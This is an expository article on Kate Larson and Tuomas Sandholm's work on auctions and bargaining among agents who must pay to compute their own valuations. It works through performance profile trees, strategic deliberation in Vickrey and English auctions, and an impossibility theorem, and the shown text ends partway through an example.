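# Kate Larson on bounded rationality and deliberation in mechanism design

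## A model of agents that must compute their own preferences

Kate Larson is a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who studies how self-interested agents, such as people, companies or programs, make decisions together. According to Larson's curriculum vitae, Larson earned a mathematics degree in Newfoundland, a master's in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis in 1999, and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004 with a thesis on mechanism design for agents with limited computing power. Larson has taught at Waterloo since 2004 and has also been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since 2019. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), Larson recalls moving from pure mathematics to decision problems in which people lack full information or are unsure of their own preferences.

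Between 2000 and 2006, Larson worked, mostly with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, on auctions and negotiations in which agents must spend time or money to find out what an outcome is worth to them. This work belongs to mechanism design, a part of game theory. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction, that turns the actions of self-interested agents into an outcome. The designer chooses only the rules, and each agent chooses its own strategy. In *Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, Larson and Sandholm pointed out that the field had traditionally assumed that agents know their preferences, so the designer only had to get agents to reveal them.

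Their running example shows what that assumption leaves out. A delivery company has trucks, depots and a list of orders, and wants to make every delivery with as little driving as possible. It can now bid on one more job in an auction. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* explains that to know what the job is worth, the company has to compare its best route plan with the new job against its best plan without it. Finding each plan means solving an NP-complete routing problem, for which no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. If the orders arrive on Friday evening and the trucks leave on Monday morning, the company will probably base its bid on two imperfect plans.

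### What the Vickrey auction takes for granted

Larson and Sandholm mostly assume private values, meaning that an item's worth to a bidder depends only on that bidder's own circumstances. A winner's gain is its valuation (what the outcome is worth to it) minus what it pays.

The standard success in this setting is the Vickrey auction, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. A truthful bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. A bid of 8 would win at the same price, but a bid of 6 would lose the auction and forgo the gain. If the best rival bid is instead 12, the truthful bidder loses and pays nothing, while a bid of 13 would win the item at a loss of 2. A bid determines whether the bidder wins but does not affect the price a winner pays, so bidding above or below the true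 valuation cannot help and may hurt. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other bidders do, and bidders don't need to predict each other's bids.

All of this assumes that the bidder knows its valuation is 10. Sandholm had noticed in the 1990s that a bidder no longer has a dominant strategy when finding that number is costly, because whether the computation is worth its cost can depend on the other bidders. Larson and Sandholm later found, in *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions*, that bidders may spend their own resources computing a rival's valuation. To get such results, they first needed an exact model of what a bidder with limited computing power does.

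### Computing a valuation

Larson and Sandholm use "deliberation" to mean computing or gathering information to determine a valuation. They assume that agents deliberate with anytime algorithms, which an agent can stop at any moment with a usable answer, and whose answer gets no worse with more time. One example is the routing program they used for experiments. It assigns the deliveries to the trucks in turn, then repeatedly removes a random delivery from the plan and reinserts it wherever it adds the least driving. The program has a workable plan at every point, and early steps usually improve it more than late ones.

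Deliberation can improve a valuation or only refine an estimate of it. In the routing case it improves the valuation, because finding a shorter route saves the company money and makes the job worth more to it. Larson and Sandholm's example of refining an estimate is a painting that may be a forgery. Research does not change the painting, but it can lower a buyer's estimate of its worth as easily as raise it. Suppose the painting is worth 100 if genuine and nothing if forged, with even odds. The buyer starts with an estimate of 50, and an expert's opinion might shift it to 80 or to 20.

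The model also needs some limit on deliberation, since an agent with free and unlimited computing would find its true valuation and bid as standard theory prescribes. One version sets a deadline of $T$ free steps, and a step spent on one problem cannot be used on another. The other version has no deadline but charges for each step, so an agent's utility is its valuation minus its payment minus its deliberation cost. With a deadline, the agent must decide what to compute on, and with costs it must also decide when to stop. In their 2001 auction paper, Larson and Sandholm compared the two versions and found substantially different equilibrium strategies in some auctions, so a designer needs to know which kind of limit bidders face.

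For example, an agent with a solution worth 4 must decide whether to stop computing or take one more step. The step costs 1 and has a 0.3 chance of raising the value to 10; otherwise the value stays at 4. The expected improvement is $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$, so the net gain is 0.8 and the agent should take the step.

### The performance profile tree

Larson and Sandholm take the 0.3 from a performance profile tree, which shows how an algorithm's answer may change with each further step. They run the algorithm on many earlier problems and combine the runs into one tree. A node's depth is the number of steps taken so far, and the node records the value reached. Each branch's probability is the share of runs at its starting node that went that way. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching a later node, and an agent at a given node needs to look only at the part of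 the tree below it.

Each node has exactly one path leading to it, so the forecast depends on the whole history of the run. Earlier methods ignored some of that history. One used a single average curve of quality against time, and another used a table that considered the current value but not how the run reached it. If two runs both stand at 10 after fifty steps, but one has been stuck there for the last forty and the other has just jumped from 6, such a table must treat them alike, though the second is probably the better candidate for more computing.

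The tree also lets an agent look further than one step ahead, which matters because a one-step check can stop too early. Change the earlier example so that the next step certainly brings nothing, and the step after it has an even chance of reaching 10. Judged alone, the next step loses 1, and a short-sighted agent stops at 4. The two steps together cost 2 and bring an expected improvement of 3, so stopping forgoes a net gain of 1. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, therefore work backwards from the ends of the tree. At a node $n$ reached after $t$ steps, the agent compares stopping with the expected value of continuing optimally:

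$$V(n,t) = \max\Big\{\, u(n) - \text{cost}(t),\;\; \sum_{n'} P(n' \mid n)\, V(n', t+1) \Big\}$$

Here $u(n)$ is the worth of the solution at that node, and the sum runs over the nodes that one more step can reach.

They built the trees from 1,000 truck-routing problems and 10,000 factory-scheduling problems, then tested this rule on new ones. They compared the results with those from the best stopping point for each run, chosen with hindsight. Averaged over the test problems, the tree achieved at least 93% of that optimum in routing and 99% in scheduling, whatever the cost of a step. The average curve fell as low as 68% in routing but never below 95% in scheduling, where the best stopping times varied less from one problem to the next. The table fell as low as 13% in routing and 7% in scheduling at middling costs, apparently because it kept computing on runs that had already stopped improving.

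These results are good for the tree, and somewhat surprising. The routing data has 1,943 time steps and 551 levels of quality, so a thousand past runs cover a tiny part of the possible tree, and the probabilities of branches far down must be based on very few cases. The tree stayed manageable because it stored only branches that some run had taken. But the test concerned a single agent deciding when to stop. In the game theory, the tree has to be common knowledge among competitors, a stronger requirement that this experiment did not test. Larson and Sandholm defend it by arguing that firms which have solved similar problems for years, using published algorithms, will end up with roughly the same tools and statistics.

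### Deliberation equilibrium, and a bargain over trucks

With several agents, the best use of computing time depends on what the others compute, so Larson and Sandholm include computing in each agent's strategy. A strategy specifies what an agent computes next and what it bids or offers after every history it might face. A deliberation equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. *Bargaining with limited computation* (Larson and Sandholm, 2001) introduced the term for a stricter form, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each strategy must be optimal from every point of the game onwards, given the agent's beliefs about what the other agent has computed, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies.

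The first application was a negotiation between two delivery companies, which *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) had analysed a year earlier. Each company can deliver its own orders with its own trucks, or the two can pool their orders and trucks and perhaps drive less. This gives three routing problems, one for each company and one for both together. Each company has $T$ free computing steps to divide among the three problems, and neither sees how the other divides them. At the deadline one company, the proposer, makes the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a payment. If the receiver accepts, they carry out the proposer's joint plan and the proposer keeps the rest of the plan's value. If the receiver refuses, each company uses the plan it has computed for itself.

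A company that knows it will be the receiver has a dominant strategy, which is to compute only on its own problem and then accept any offer at least as good as its own plan. Nobody will use a joint plan it computes, and its own plan is what it gets if it refuses.

The proposer's choice is harder, but it has a simple answer when the algorithms are predictable, meaning that everyone knows in advance what a given number of steps will yield. The proposer then spends all its time on either the joint problem or its own. Suppose that all its time would produce a joint plan worth 20 or a plan of its own worth 10, and that the receiver will reach a fallback worth 8. If the proposer works on the joint problem, it offers 8, the receiver accepts, and the proposer keeps 12, which is more than the 10 it would get alone. If the joint plan were worth only 17, the proposer would keep 9 and do better alone.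 Splitting its time would be a mistake in either case, because the proposer uses only one of the two plans and wastes the steps spent on the other. The exception is when an algorithm has stopped improving, since the spare steps can then go anywhere without harm.

The analysis is more complicated when the algorithms are unpredictable, because the proposer no longer knows the receiver's fallback and has to weigh a low offer's larger profit against its larger risk of refusal. Suppose the joint plan is worth 20, the proposer's own plan is worth 5, and the receiver's fallback is 6 or 10 with equal probability. An offer of 6 earns the proposer 14 half the time and 5 otherwise, or 9.5 on average. An offer of 10 is always accepted and earns 10. If the proposer knew the receiver's fallback, it could offer exactly that amount and expect 12. The proposer may therefore gain by using a step on the receiver's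 routing problem, even if this makes the joint plan somewhat worse. In equilibrium, the proposer may switch several times among all three problems as results come in.

Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm for finding the proposer's best plan. It first finds the best offer for every state the proposer's computing could have reached by the deadline, then works back one step at a time, choosing at each state the computation with the highest expected payoff. Their bound on the algorithm's running time has the square of the number of steps in the exponent. The number of states alone grows fast, though the bound seems loose. With two branches at every node, a proposer with 5 steps can finish in 672 states, and one with 20 steps in about 242 million. For predictable algorithms, the running time grows only with the square of the number of steps, even when the deadline is uncertain.

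If neither company knows who will propose, each wants a strong fallback in case it receives the offer and a good joint plan in case it makes one. Suppose company A expects company B to have worked out a fallback and so plans a generous offer. A cannot see what B computes, so B would get that offer anyway and does better to spend its time on the joint plan. But if A expects B to do that, A offers next to nothing, and B may be better off with a fallback. Larson and Sandholm report that some instances have only a mixed equilibrium, in which the companies choose at random, with fixed probabilities, what to compute. In their 2001 article, they add that in some instances the only equilibrium outcome is not Pareto efficient, meaning that another outcome would help one company without hurting the other.

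Larson and Sandholm's sequel, *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents*, replaces the single final offer with a game in which the two sides can trade offers after every computing step. As long as the algorithms keep improving, both sides compute without making a serious offer until the first deadline, when they bargain as in the simpler game. Early offers give away information, and a company whose early offer is accepted also learns that it offered too much.

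### Who pays for working out the strategy?

The model has an awkward gap, because each step of work on a valuation takes an agent time or money, but working out the equilibrium takes neither. The model assumes that a company that cannot route its own trucks optimally can still solve a game over every state its own and its rival's computing might reach.

In the alternating-offers paper, Larson and Sandholm concede that revising beliefs about the other side may take too much computation for a limited agent, but reply that in some versions of the game the agent can compute its policy offline, before the actual problem arrives. This seems reasonable for a dispatcher who faces the same kind of weekend fifty times a year, but not for a negotiation that happens once. Computing the policy offline also does not remove the exponential growth.

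Larson and Sandholm assume a perfect controller, although a decent rule of thumb would take much less computation. They accept approximations for an agent acting alone but argue that "any deviation from full normativity can be catastrophic in games". If a designer cannot guarantee that the recommended strategy is an agent's best one, the agent may switch to another, and a strategy close to the recommended one can still lead to a very different outcome for the group. This is a sound reason to analyse optimal controllers, but it also weakens the model's predictions. Real agents will run approximate controllers, so by the same argument their behaviour may end up far from the equilibrium. The model is safer as a benchmark, and as a source of counterexamples to claims that bidders in an auction need not guess about their rivals, than as a forecast of what particular bidders will do.

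Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, model the penalty for computation differently. In their games each player chooses a program to play on its behalf, and its payoff depends on the moves made and on the complexity of the programs, for instance their running time. The penalty therefore applies to executing a strategy, whatever that strategy computes. Familiar results then fail. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if the penalty is 1 for a program that always makes the same move and 2 for a program that randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and has a smaller penalty, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is stable either, since at least one player would rather switch. The revelation principle, that a designer can achieve anything achievable by asking agents for their private information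 and making honesty worthwhile, also fails, because the penalty for sending the full information may be too large.

Halpern and Pass regard such failures as a reason to rethink basic notions, and they identify conditions that restore equilibria, including that randomising carries no penalty. But they do not fully close Larson and Sandholm's gap. They say their model does not penalise players for discovering which program is best, and they defend this for players with enough experience to know how the programs behave. A designer can add a penalty for searching for a new strategy, but must then specify it. Their example does expose a weakness in the bargaining results. When the only deliberation equilibrium is mixed, each company is indifferent among the plans it randomises over. Even a tiny penalty for randomising would therefore push it towards a definite plan, and no set of definite plans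 is stable in those instances.

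## Why bidders work out their rivals' valuations

Sandholm (2000) showed in *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* that bidders in a Vickrey auction lose their dominant strategy when they have to pay to learn their valuations. A bidder who cares only about its average gain should still bid what it currently expects the item to be worth, so the difficulty lies in deciding whether to pay.

Thompson and Leyton-Brown give a small example in *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions* (2007). Two bidders each value an item at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each can learn its own value for a fee, say 0.1. A bidder who does not pay the fee bids its expected value, 0.5.

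- If the rival has paid, the uninformed bidder wins for nothing whenever the rival's value is 0, and expects to gain 0.25. Paying the fee would leave it with only 0.15.
- If the rival has not paid and also bids 0.5, the uninformed bidder gains nothing, while paying the fee would bring it 0.15.

Each bidder therefore wants to pay only if the other does not, and neither has a dominant strategy.

In this example a bidder can research only its own valuation. Larson and Sandholm's 2001 paper drops that restriction.

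### Results for the standard auctions

Larson and Sandholm distinguish two ways a bidder can take a rival into account. In strategic deliberation, which their 2001 paper calls strong strategic computation, the bidder uses its resources to work on the rival's valuation problem, for instance by running a routing program on the rival's orders. In weak strategic computation, the bidder only consults the statistics in the rival's performance profile tree. Larson and Sandholm consider the strong form worse because the bidder uses resources on work that cannot improve its own valuation, and so may do less work on its own problem.

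If the algorithms are predictable, the profile already gives the result of every step, so a bidder would learn nothing by running the rival's problem. Larson and Sandholm show that in a Vickrey auction only the weak form can occur with predictable algorithms, while unpredictable ones can produce the strong form in equilibrium. Even then, the bidder may learn only part of what it wants to know. If the rival's algorithm makes random choices, a copy of it may reach a different answer, so the bidder has to try several runs the rival might have had.

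The 2001 paper covers five kinds of auction. In a first-price auction the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it. In a Dutch auction the price falls until someone accepts it, and in an English auction bids rise until only one bidder is left. The generalized Vickrey auction sells several items at once, takes bids on combinations of them, and charges each winner what its presence costs the other bidders. The table shows where bidders can have reason to speculate about their rivals in equilibrium.

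| Auction | Bidders know their valuations | Computing is free until a deadline | Every computing step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | yes | yes |
| Dutch | yes | yes | yes |
| Vickrey | no | no | yes |
| English | no | no | yes |
| Generalized Vickrey, predictable algorithms | no | weak form only | weak form only |
| Generalized Vickrey, unpredictable algorithms | no | yes | yes |

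The first two rows are unsurprising because a winner who pays its own bid wants to bid just above the best rival. A bidder with a valuation of 20 would therefore like to know whether that rival will offer 4 or 15. Bidders in these auctions guess about each other anyway, and they will compute to improve the guess if computing takes little enough effort.

The Vickrey and English rows show why the kind of limit matters. A bidder with free steps and a single item to value has no better use for those steps than working on its own problem. Once each step costs something, the bidder can save money by stopping, so it wants to know beforehand whether its work will be wasted. With several items, even a bidder with free steps has to choose, because time spent valuing one item can't be spent on the others. If a rival is almost certain to outbid it for the first item, the bidder should work on the second.

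### A Vickrey auction in numbers

An invented example, simpler than a real routing problem, shows when the strong form is worthwhile. Two bidders compete for one item, which is worth nothing to a bidder who has not computed how to use it. If bidder 1 computes its value, it will find 30 or 4, and if bidder 2 does, it will find 20 or 2, each with probability one half. Computing costs bidder 1 almost nothing, so it works out its value and bids it. Bidder 2 must pay 3 to compute its own value but only 1 to compute bidder 1's.

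Bidder 2 can win profitably only if its own value is 20 and bidder 1's is 4, in which case it gains 16. It has three plans worth considering:

- If it does nothing, it earns 0.
- If it computes its own value first, it pays 3 and has a one-in-four chance of gaining 16, so it expects 1.
- If it examines bidder 1's problem first, it pays 1. Half the time it finds a value of 30 and gives up. Otherwise it pays 3 more for an even chance of gaining 16, which is worth 5 on average. The whole plan is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5$.

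So bidder 2 should work out its rival's valuation first. Knowing that valuation does not change what bidder 2 would bid for an item it has already valued, but half the time it lets bidder 2 skip valuing the item.

To see when this holds more generally, let $p$ be the probability that bidder 1's value is high, $q$ the probability that bidder 2's is high, $G$ bidder 2's gain from winning, and $K$ the cost of its own problem. Examining the rival still costs 1. Computing its own value first is worth $(1-p)qG - K$, and examining the rival first is worth $-1 + (1-p)(qG - K)$. The second plan beats the first when $pK \geq 1$, meaning that the expected saving covers the cost of looking. It beats doing nothing when $(1-p)(qG - K) \geq 1$. Together these give

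$$\frac{1}{p} \;\leq\; K \;\leq\; qG - \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

In the example, $K$, bidder 2's cost of solving its own problem, must lie between 2 and 6. Bidder 2 solves its own problem if $K$ is below 2 and stays out if $K$ is above 6.

Larson and Sandholm use an instance of this form in 2004 to prove that the trouble extends to sealed-bid auctions in general, and their 2005 version repeats it. The inequalities in the 2004 proof agree with the ones above, but both papers then give a different lower bound, which in this notation is

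$$\frac{p + (1-p)q}{1 - (1-p)q}.$$

This bound also multiplies the costs by $q$, as if bidder 2, after finding its rival weak, paid to compute its own value only when that value turned out to be high. In the example, the bound comes out as 1 instead of 2. It would therefore allow a cost of 1.5, but at that cost bidder 2 earns 2.5 by computing its own value first and only 2.25 by examining its rival first. The error does not affect the existence result, since the proof needs only one suitable value of $K$ and the corrected range contains many.

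### How much depends on the assumptions?

The assumption that an unexamined item is worth nothing matters more. Thompson and Leyton-Brown defend it for cases like routing, where a company cannot use the item without a workable plan, and note that a seller could also require bidders to commit to a plan when they bid. But it does not fit a buyer who can enjoy a painting without researching it. Suppose the item in the example were worth its average of 11 to bidder 2 without any computing. Bidding 11 without computing would then win whenever bidder 1's value was 4. The average gain would be 7 when the bid won and 3.5 overall, which is more than either plan that involves computing would yield.

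The example also works only if bidders must stop computing when the auctioneer collects the bids. Larson and Sandholm assume this for the Vickrey auction in *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents*. If bidder 2 could bid without computing and compute only after winning, it would win half the time. When it won, it would get an average value of 11 and pay 4 for the item and 3 for the computing. Its expected payoff would be 2, which is again better than 1.5.

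Strategic deliberation doesn't depend on either assumption, though. The blind bid does well in both cases because bidder 2 risks little by paying 4 for an item that may be worth only 2 to it. The blind bid does worse if bidder 1's value is 40 or 14, which it now knows from the start, and bidder 2's is 30 or 2. Bidder 2 still gains 16 by winning with a high value, so the two computing plans are still worth 1 and 1.5. If the unexamined item is worth its average of 16, a blind bid of 16 gains 2 half the time, so it is worth only 1. If the item is worth nothing until bidder 2 computes, but it may do so after winning, the blind bid loses 0.5 on average. In both cases the best plan is to examine the rival first, which is worth 1.5.

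Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, cites the 2001 paper and concludes that where bidders must work to estimate their values, "the Vickrey auction does not work". This is too strong, because a bidder who has finished computing in these examples still does best to bid the value it has found. But the bidder no longer has a rule for deciding what to compute that holds whatever its rivals do.

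### Why an English auction can fail too

Larson and Sandholm found the English auction their most interesting case because a bidder may still spend computing effort on working out a rival's valuation, even though bidders learn about each other without that effort as the price rises.

In the revised example, bidder 1 keeps bidding up to a price of 14 whether its value is 14 or 40, so bidder 2 learns nothing until then. If bidder 1 drops out at 14, bidder 2 learns that its rival had the lower value, but it has also just bought the item. If bidder 1 keeps bidding, bidder 2 learns that it cannot win profitably. This free information comes too late to help bidder 2 decide whether to work out its own value before buying, so it is still worth paying 1 to learn bidder 1's value earlier.

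Larson and Sandholm's own proof has the same structure. One bidder can compute its value for the item at no cost, while the other would have to pay twice as much to compute its own value as to compute its rival's. The second bidder's best move may be to compute the rival's value, to compute its own or to withdraw. Small differences in the probabilities of high and low values determine which, so a designer could not tell from the auction rules alone whether strategic deliberation would occur.

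They also prove that no bidder in an English auction gains by working on its rivals' valuation problems if at most one bidder has an unpredictable algorithm. A bidder with a predictable algorithm knows in advance the highest value it can reach after paying for the computing, so it can bid up to that amount and compute only if it wins. The bidder with the unpredictable algorithm can read its rivals' values from their profiles, so it gains nothing by computing them itself.

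Rising prices can still be useful despite the English auction result. With more than two bidders, some withdraw while the others can still act on that information. Thompson and Leyton-Brown cite earlier work in which multistage auctions raised more revenue than sealed-bid auctions and kept deliberation costs lower. Parkes, in *Optimal auction design for agents with hard valuation problems* (2000), had already treated auction design as a way to get the right bidders to deliberate for the right amount of time. But bidders in that model could deliberate only about their own valuations, so the problem Larson and Sandholm found could not arise.

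### Does it happen with realistic problems?

These results all show what can happen in specially constructed instances. In *Experiments on deliberation equilibria in auctions* (2004), Larson and Sandholm tested whether realistic valuation problems lead to the same behaviour, using auctions built from two sets of problems, one on routing and one on scheduling. The routing data came from a real dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. They randomly split the deliveries in half between two bidders, then made 1,000 problems per bidder by drawing 60 deliveries at a time from that bidder's half. The scheduling problems, also 1,000 per bidder, came from a standard benchmark generator. Each had 100 jobs to run on one machine, with penalties for finishing late.

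Two bidders competed for a contract in a reverse Vickrey auction, in which the lowest bid wins and the buyer pays the second-lowest bid, up to a maximum price. Before bidding, each bidder could take up to two computing steps. At each step, the bidder could work on its own problem, work on its rival's, or do nothing. Larson and Sandholm used Gambit, a program for solving games, to find all the deliberation equilibria.

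They first made each bidder's steps cost the same on both problems, although one bidder could face higher costs than the other. No equilibrium involved strategic deliberation. This fits the condition derived above, since $K$ is 1 when costs are equal, while $1/p$ is more than 1 unless the rival is certain to be strong. Each bidder still had to consider what the other would do. In one scheduling auction, a step cost one bidder 50,000 and the other 25,000. With a maximum price of 25,000, neither bidder computed. At 50,000, only the bidder with the lower cost did. At 100,000 there were three equilibria: either bidder could be the only one to compute, or both could randomise.

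Strategic deliberation did occur when examining the rival's problem cost less than examining one's own. In the routing auctions, Larson and Sandholm varied the cost of a step from 1,000 to 10 million. When bidder 1 could examine its rival's problem for 1,000 a step, it did so with some probability in almost every mixed equilibrium. At 2.5 million it never did. Most of these auctions also had pure equilibria in which one bidder worked on its own problem and the other did nothing. The analysis does not determine which equilibrium real bidders would reach, so the routing results are stronger evidence that strategic deliberation is possible than that it is likely.

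One scheduling test gave a stronger result. Bidder 2 paid 100 per step on either bidder's problem, and bidder 1 paid 100 per step on its own. Larson and Sandholm gradually lowered what bidder 1 paid per step on bidder 2's problem. At 97 or more, the only equilibrium had each bidder take one step on its own problem. Below 97, a discount of about 3%, the only equilibrium had bidder 1 examine its rival's problem first.

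That figure probably reflects this particular contest more than auctions in general. In the two-value example, a bidder will examine its rival first only if doing so costs less than $p$ times the cost of solving its own problem. A threshold of 97% therefore suggests a rival that is almost certain to be strong, and one of the paper's scheduling trees does reach the best quality level after a single step 96% of the time. Examining such a rival first nearly always saves the bidder the full cost of solving its own problem. If the rival were strong only half the time, the threshold would be 50%.

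Larson and Sandholm conclude that strategic deliberation occurs "in practice", but they computed how ideal bidders would behave and did not observe real ones. They also chose the costs to cover the range where behaviour changes, so the results cannot show how often real bidders face such costs. Because Gambit could handle only small games, they limited bidders to two steps and rounded solution quality so coarsely that some trees had only two or three levels. They accept that more steps might produce strategic deliberation even with equal costs per step. That seems plausible, because a bidder whose own problem takes many steps and whose rival's takes few is in much the same position as one whose costs per step differ between the two problems.

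Research on real auctions offers only indirect support. Rasmusen (2006), in *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions*, explains the flurries of last-minute bids in some auctions by the cost of learning one's own value. An early bid might prompt a rival to research the item more carefully, so bidders wait until the rival has no time to do so. In Rasmusen's explanation, bidders consider their rivals' deliberation and try to prevent it, but they do not need to work out a rival's valuation.

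## The cost of selfish computing and the impossibility theorem

Bidders who choose their own computing may duplicate each other's work or compute valuations that turn out not to matter. *Miscomputing Ratio* (Larson and Sandholm, 2002) introduced a measure of this loss, and Larson and Sandholm extended it in a 2003 paper with the same title. They imagine a controller who knows every bidder's algorithm and costs and tells each bidder what to compute, but leaves the bidding to them. The miscomputing ratio is the highest welfare such a controller could achieve, divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium when the bidders choose their own computing. Welfare is the sum of the participants' gains. A ratio of 1 means the controller could not improve on the bidders' own choices.

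### Who bears the cost?

Suppose two bidders in a Vickrey auction have predictable algorithms. By the deadline, bidder 1 can reach a valuation of 10 and bidder 2 a valuation of 9, and the item is worth nothing to a bidder who has not computed. If computing is free, both compute, and bidder 1 wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. A controller would stop bidder 2 from computing, so bidder 1 would win at a price of zero and gain 10. The ratio of the two gains is 10. It grows without limit as bidder 2's valuation approaches 10, and at 9.99 it is 1,000. In 2002, Larson and Sandholm could bound the ratio only for cases where the two highest valuations are sure to differ by some minimum amount.

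But the 9 the bidders lose goes to the seller. If welfare includes the seller, the total is 10 with or without the controller, and the ratio is 1. Larson and Sandholm prove that this ratio is 1 for any number of bidders with predictable algorithms, as long as computing is free until a deadline. The ratio for the bidders alone therefore mostly measures price competition, since a controller who keeps all but one bidder out of the auction lowers the price as a bidding ring would.

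They also show that charging for computing can reduce the bidders' ratio to 1. The table lists the gains of bidder 1 and bidder 2, in that order, when each must pay a fixed charge to compute.

| Who computes | Charge of 0.5 | Charge of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 and −0.5 | −1 and −2 |
| Only bidder 1 | 9.5 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| Only bidder 2 | 0 and 8.5 | 0 and 7 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

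With a charge of 0.5, bidder 1 gains by computing regardless of what bidder 2 does, so bidder 2 stays out. The bidders together gain 9.5, which is also the most a controller could achieve under the same charge. But the seller's revenue falls from 9 to 0, so a seller has little reason to impose the charge. As examples of who might impose it, Larson and Sandholm give a supercomputer centre that bills users by the hour and the owner of a platform that runs the bidding programs.

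Larson and Sandholm claim that bidder 1 computing alone is the only equilibrium for any charge up to 9. This is wrong because the charge must be smaller than the gap between the two valuations, which is 1 here. With a charge of 2, bidder 1 would lose money by computing alongside bidder 2, so there is a second equilibrium in which only bidder 2, the weaker bidder, computes. In a third, bidder 1 computes with probability 7/9 and bidder 2 with probability 8/9. Both then gain nothing on average, and the bidders' ratio is infinite. They also say the designer needs to know nothing about the bidders' performance profiles, since a small charge may be enough. But how small the charge must be depends on the gap between the valuations, which the designer does not know.

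Another of their examples, once corrected, shows a loss that remains when welfare includes the seller. Two bidders can each reach the same valuation $V$, and each has a private computing cost drawn evenly from 0 to $K$. A bidder who computes alone wins for nothing, but if both compute, the price rises to $V$ and neither recovers its cost. In a symmetric equilibrium, each bidder computes only if its cost is below some cutoff $c$. A bidder whose cost is exactly $c$ must be indifferent, so its cost equals $V$ times the probability that the rival stays out:

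$$c = V\left(1 - \frac{c}{K}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{VK}{V+K}.$$

Larson and Sandholm instead give $VK/(2(K+1))$, because they integrate over the rival's cutoff as if it were random. With $V = 6$ and $K = 3$, their formula gives a cutoff of 2.25. A bidder with that cost would face a rival who computes three quarters of the time, so it would pay 2.25 for an average gain of 1.5.

The correct cutoff is 2. Each bidder then computes two thirds of the time, so both compute in 4/9 of auctions and neither does in 1/9. Total welfare, including the seller's revenue, averages 4. A controller who could see the costs would always have the bidder with the lower cost compute, and welfare would average 5. The ratio of the two averages is 1.25, and the whole loss comes from duplicated work and from items that nobody is ready to use.

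### The revelation principle for deliberative agents

A charge for computing is separate from the auction's rules. Larson and Sandholm also wanted to know whether a designer could choose rules that gave bidders no reason to study each other's valuation problems.

Designers usually start from the revelation principle, which lets them replace any mechanism with a direct one in which agents do best by reporting truthfully. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its private information once. To prove the principle, one constructs a direct mechanism that uses each agent's report to play the strategy the agent would have played in the original mechanism. If an agent lied, the new mechanism would play a strategy suited to an agent with different information.

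Larson and Sandholm show that this construction still works for deliberative agents if their private information includes everything they would use to find their valuations. Each agent reports its algorithms, its performance profiles, its costs and the problem it has to solve. The mechanism does the computing and bills the agent for it. In the trucking example, every delivery company would give the auctioneer its routing software, statistics on the software's past runs and its orders, and the auctioneer would plan routes for all of them before choosing a winner.

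Larson and Sandholm consider this unreasonable because agents could hardly communicate so much and the auctioneer would need enough computing power to solve everyone's problems. Halpern and Pass's objection that sending the full information may be too great a burden for an agent also applies. The principle still holds mathematically, but designers can no longer use it to reduce their task to collecting truthful valuations.

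### Three properties that conflict

Larson and Sandholm therefore propose three properties that a good mechanism for deliberative agents should have:

- It should be preference-formation-independent, which means that it takes no part in working out the agents' valuations. Agents may report valuations or expected valuations, but not their algorithms or performance profiles.
- It should be deliberation-proof, so that in equilibrium no agent gains by spending resources on another agent's valuation problem.
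- It should be non-misleading, so that no agent has reason to make others believe its true valuation is impossible. This is weaker than truthfulness. A bidder with a valuation of 10 may say that the item is worth more than 6 to it, but it should have no reason to say more than 12.

Some useless mechanisms have all three properties. If a coin toss decides who gets the item, nobody has any reason to study a rival or to mislead one. Larson and Sandholm exclude these by considering only strategy-dependent mechanisms, in which each agent can change the outcome in at least one situation by acting differently. Any mechanism that maximises total welfare must be strategy-dependent.

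They first prove that no strategy-dependent direct mechanism has all three properties for every possible set of deliberative agents. The proof starts with an arbitrary direct mechanism that is preference-formation-independent and non-misleading. Its bidders report their valuations once and truthfully. A winner does best by reporting truthfully only if its price depends on the rival's report and not on its own, since otherwise it would adjust its report to lower the price.

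Larson and Sandholm then construct two bidders for whom this mechanism is not deliberation-proof. The costs follow the pattern of the earlier Vickrey example. Given the valuations, bidder 1 always wins when it is strong, and bidder 2 wins only if it is strong and bidder 1 is weak. With only one round of reports, bidder 2 can find out whether bidder 1 is strong only by working on bidder 1's problem.

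### Why revealing more information does not help

A mechanism with several stages could give bidder 2 this information. To cover such mechanisms, Larson and Sandholm describe each one by its feedback, which is what every agent learns at every stage. Bidders in a sealed-bid auction learn nothing until the result, whereas bidders in an English auction see the current price and, in some versions, who is still bidding. Their main theorem is that no strategy-dependent mechanism, with any number of stages and any feedback, has all three properties for every possible set of deliberative agents.

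The earlier two-bidder example shows why. Bidder 1's valuation is 30 or 4 and bidder 2's is 20 or 2, each with equal probability. Bidder 2 can pay 3 to solve its own problem or 1 to solve bidder 1's. Suppose the seller opens a Vickrey auction by asking bidder 1 whether its valuation is above 10.

If the seller keeps the answer secret, bidder 2 knows no more than it would in an ordinary sealed-bid auction and pays 1 to examine bidder 1's problem, so the mechanism is not deliberation-proof.

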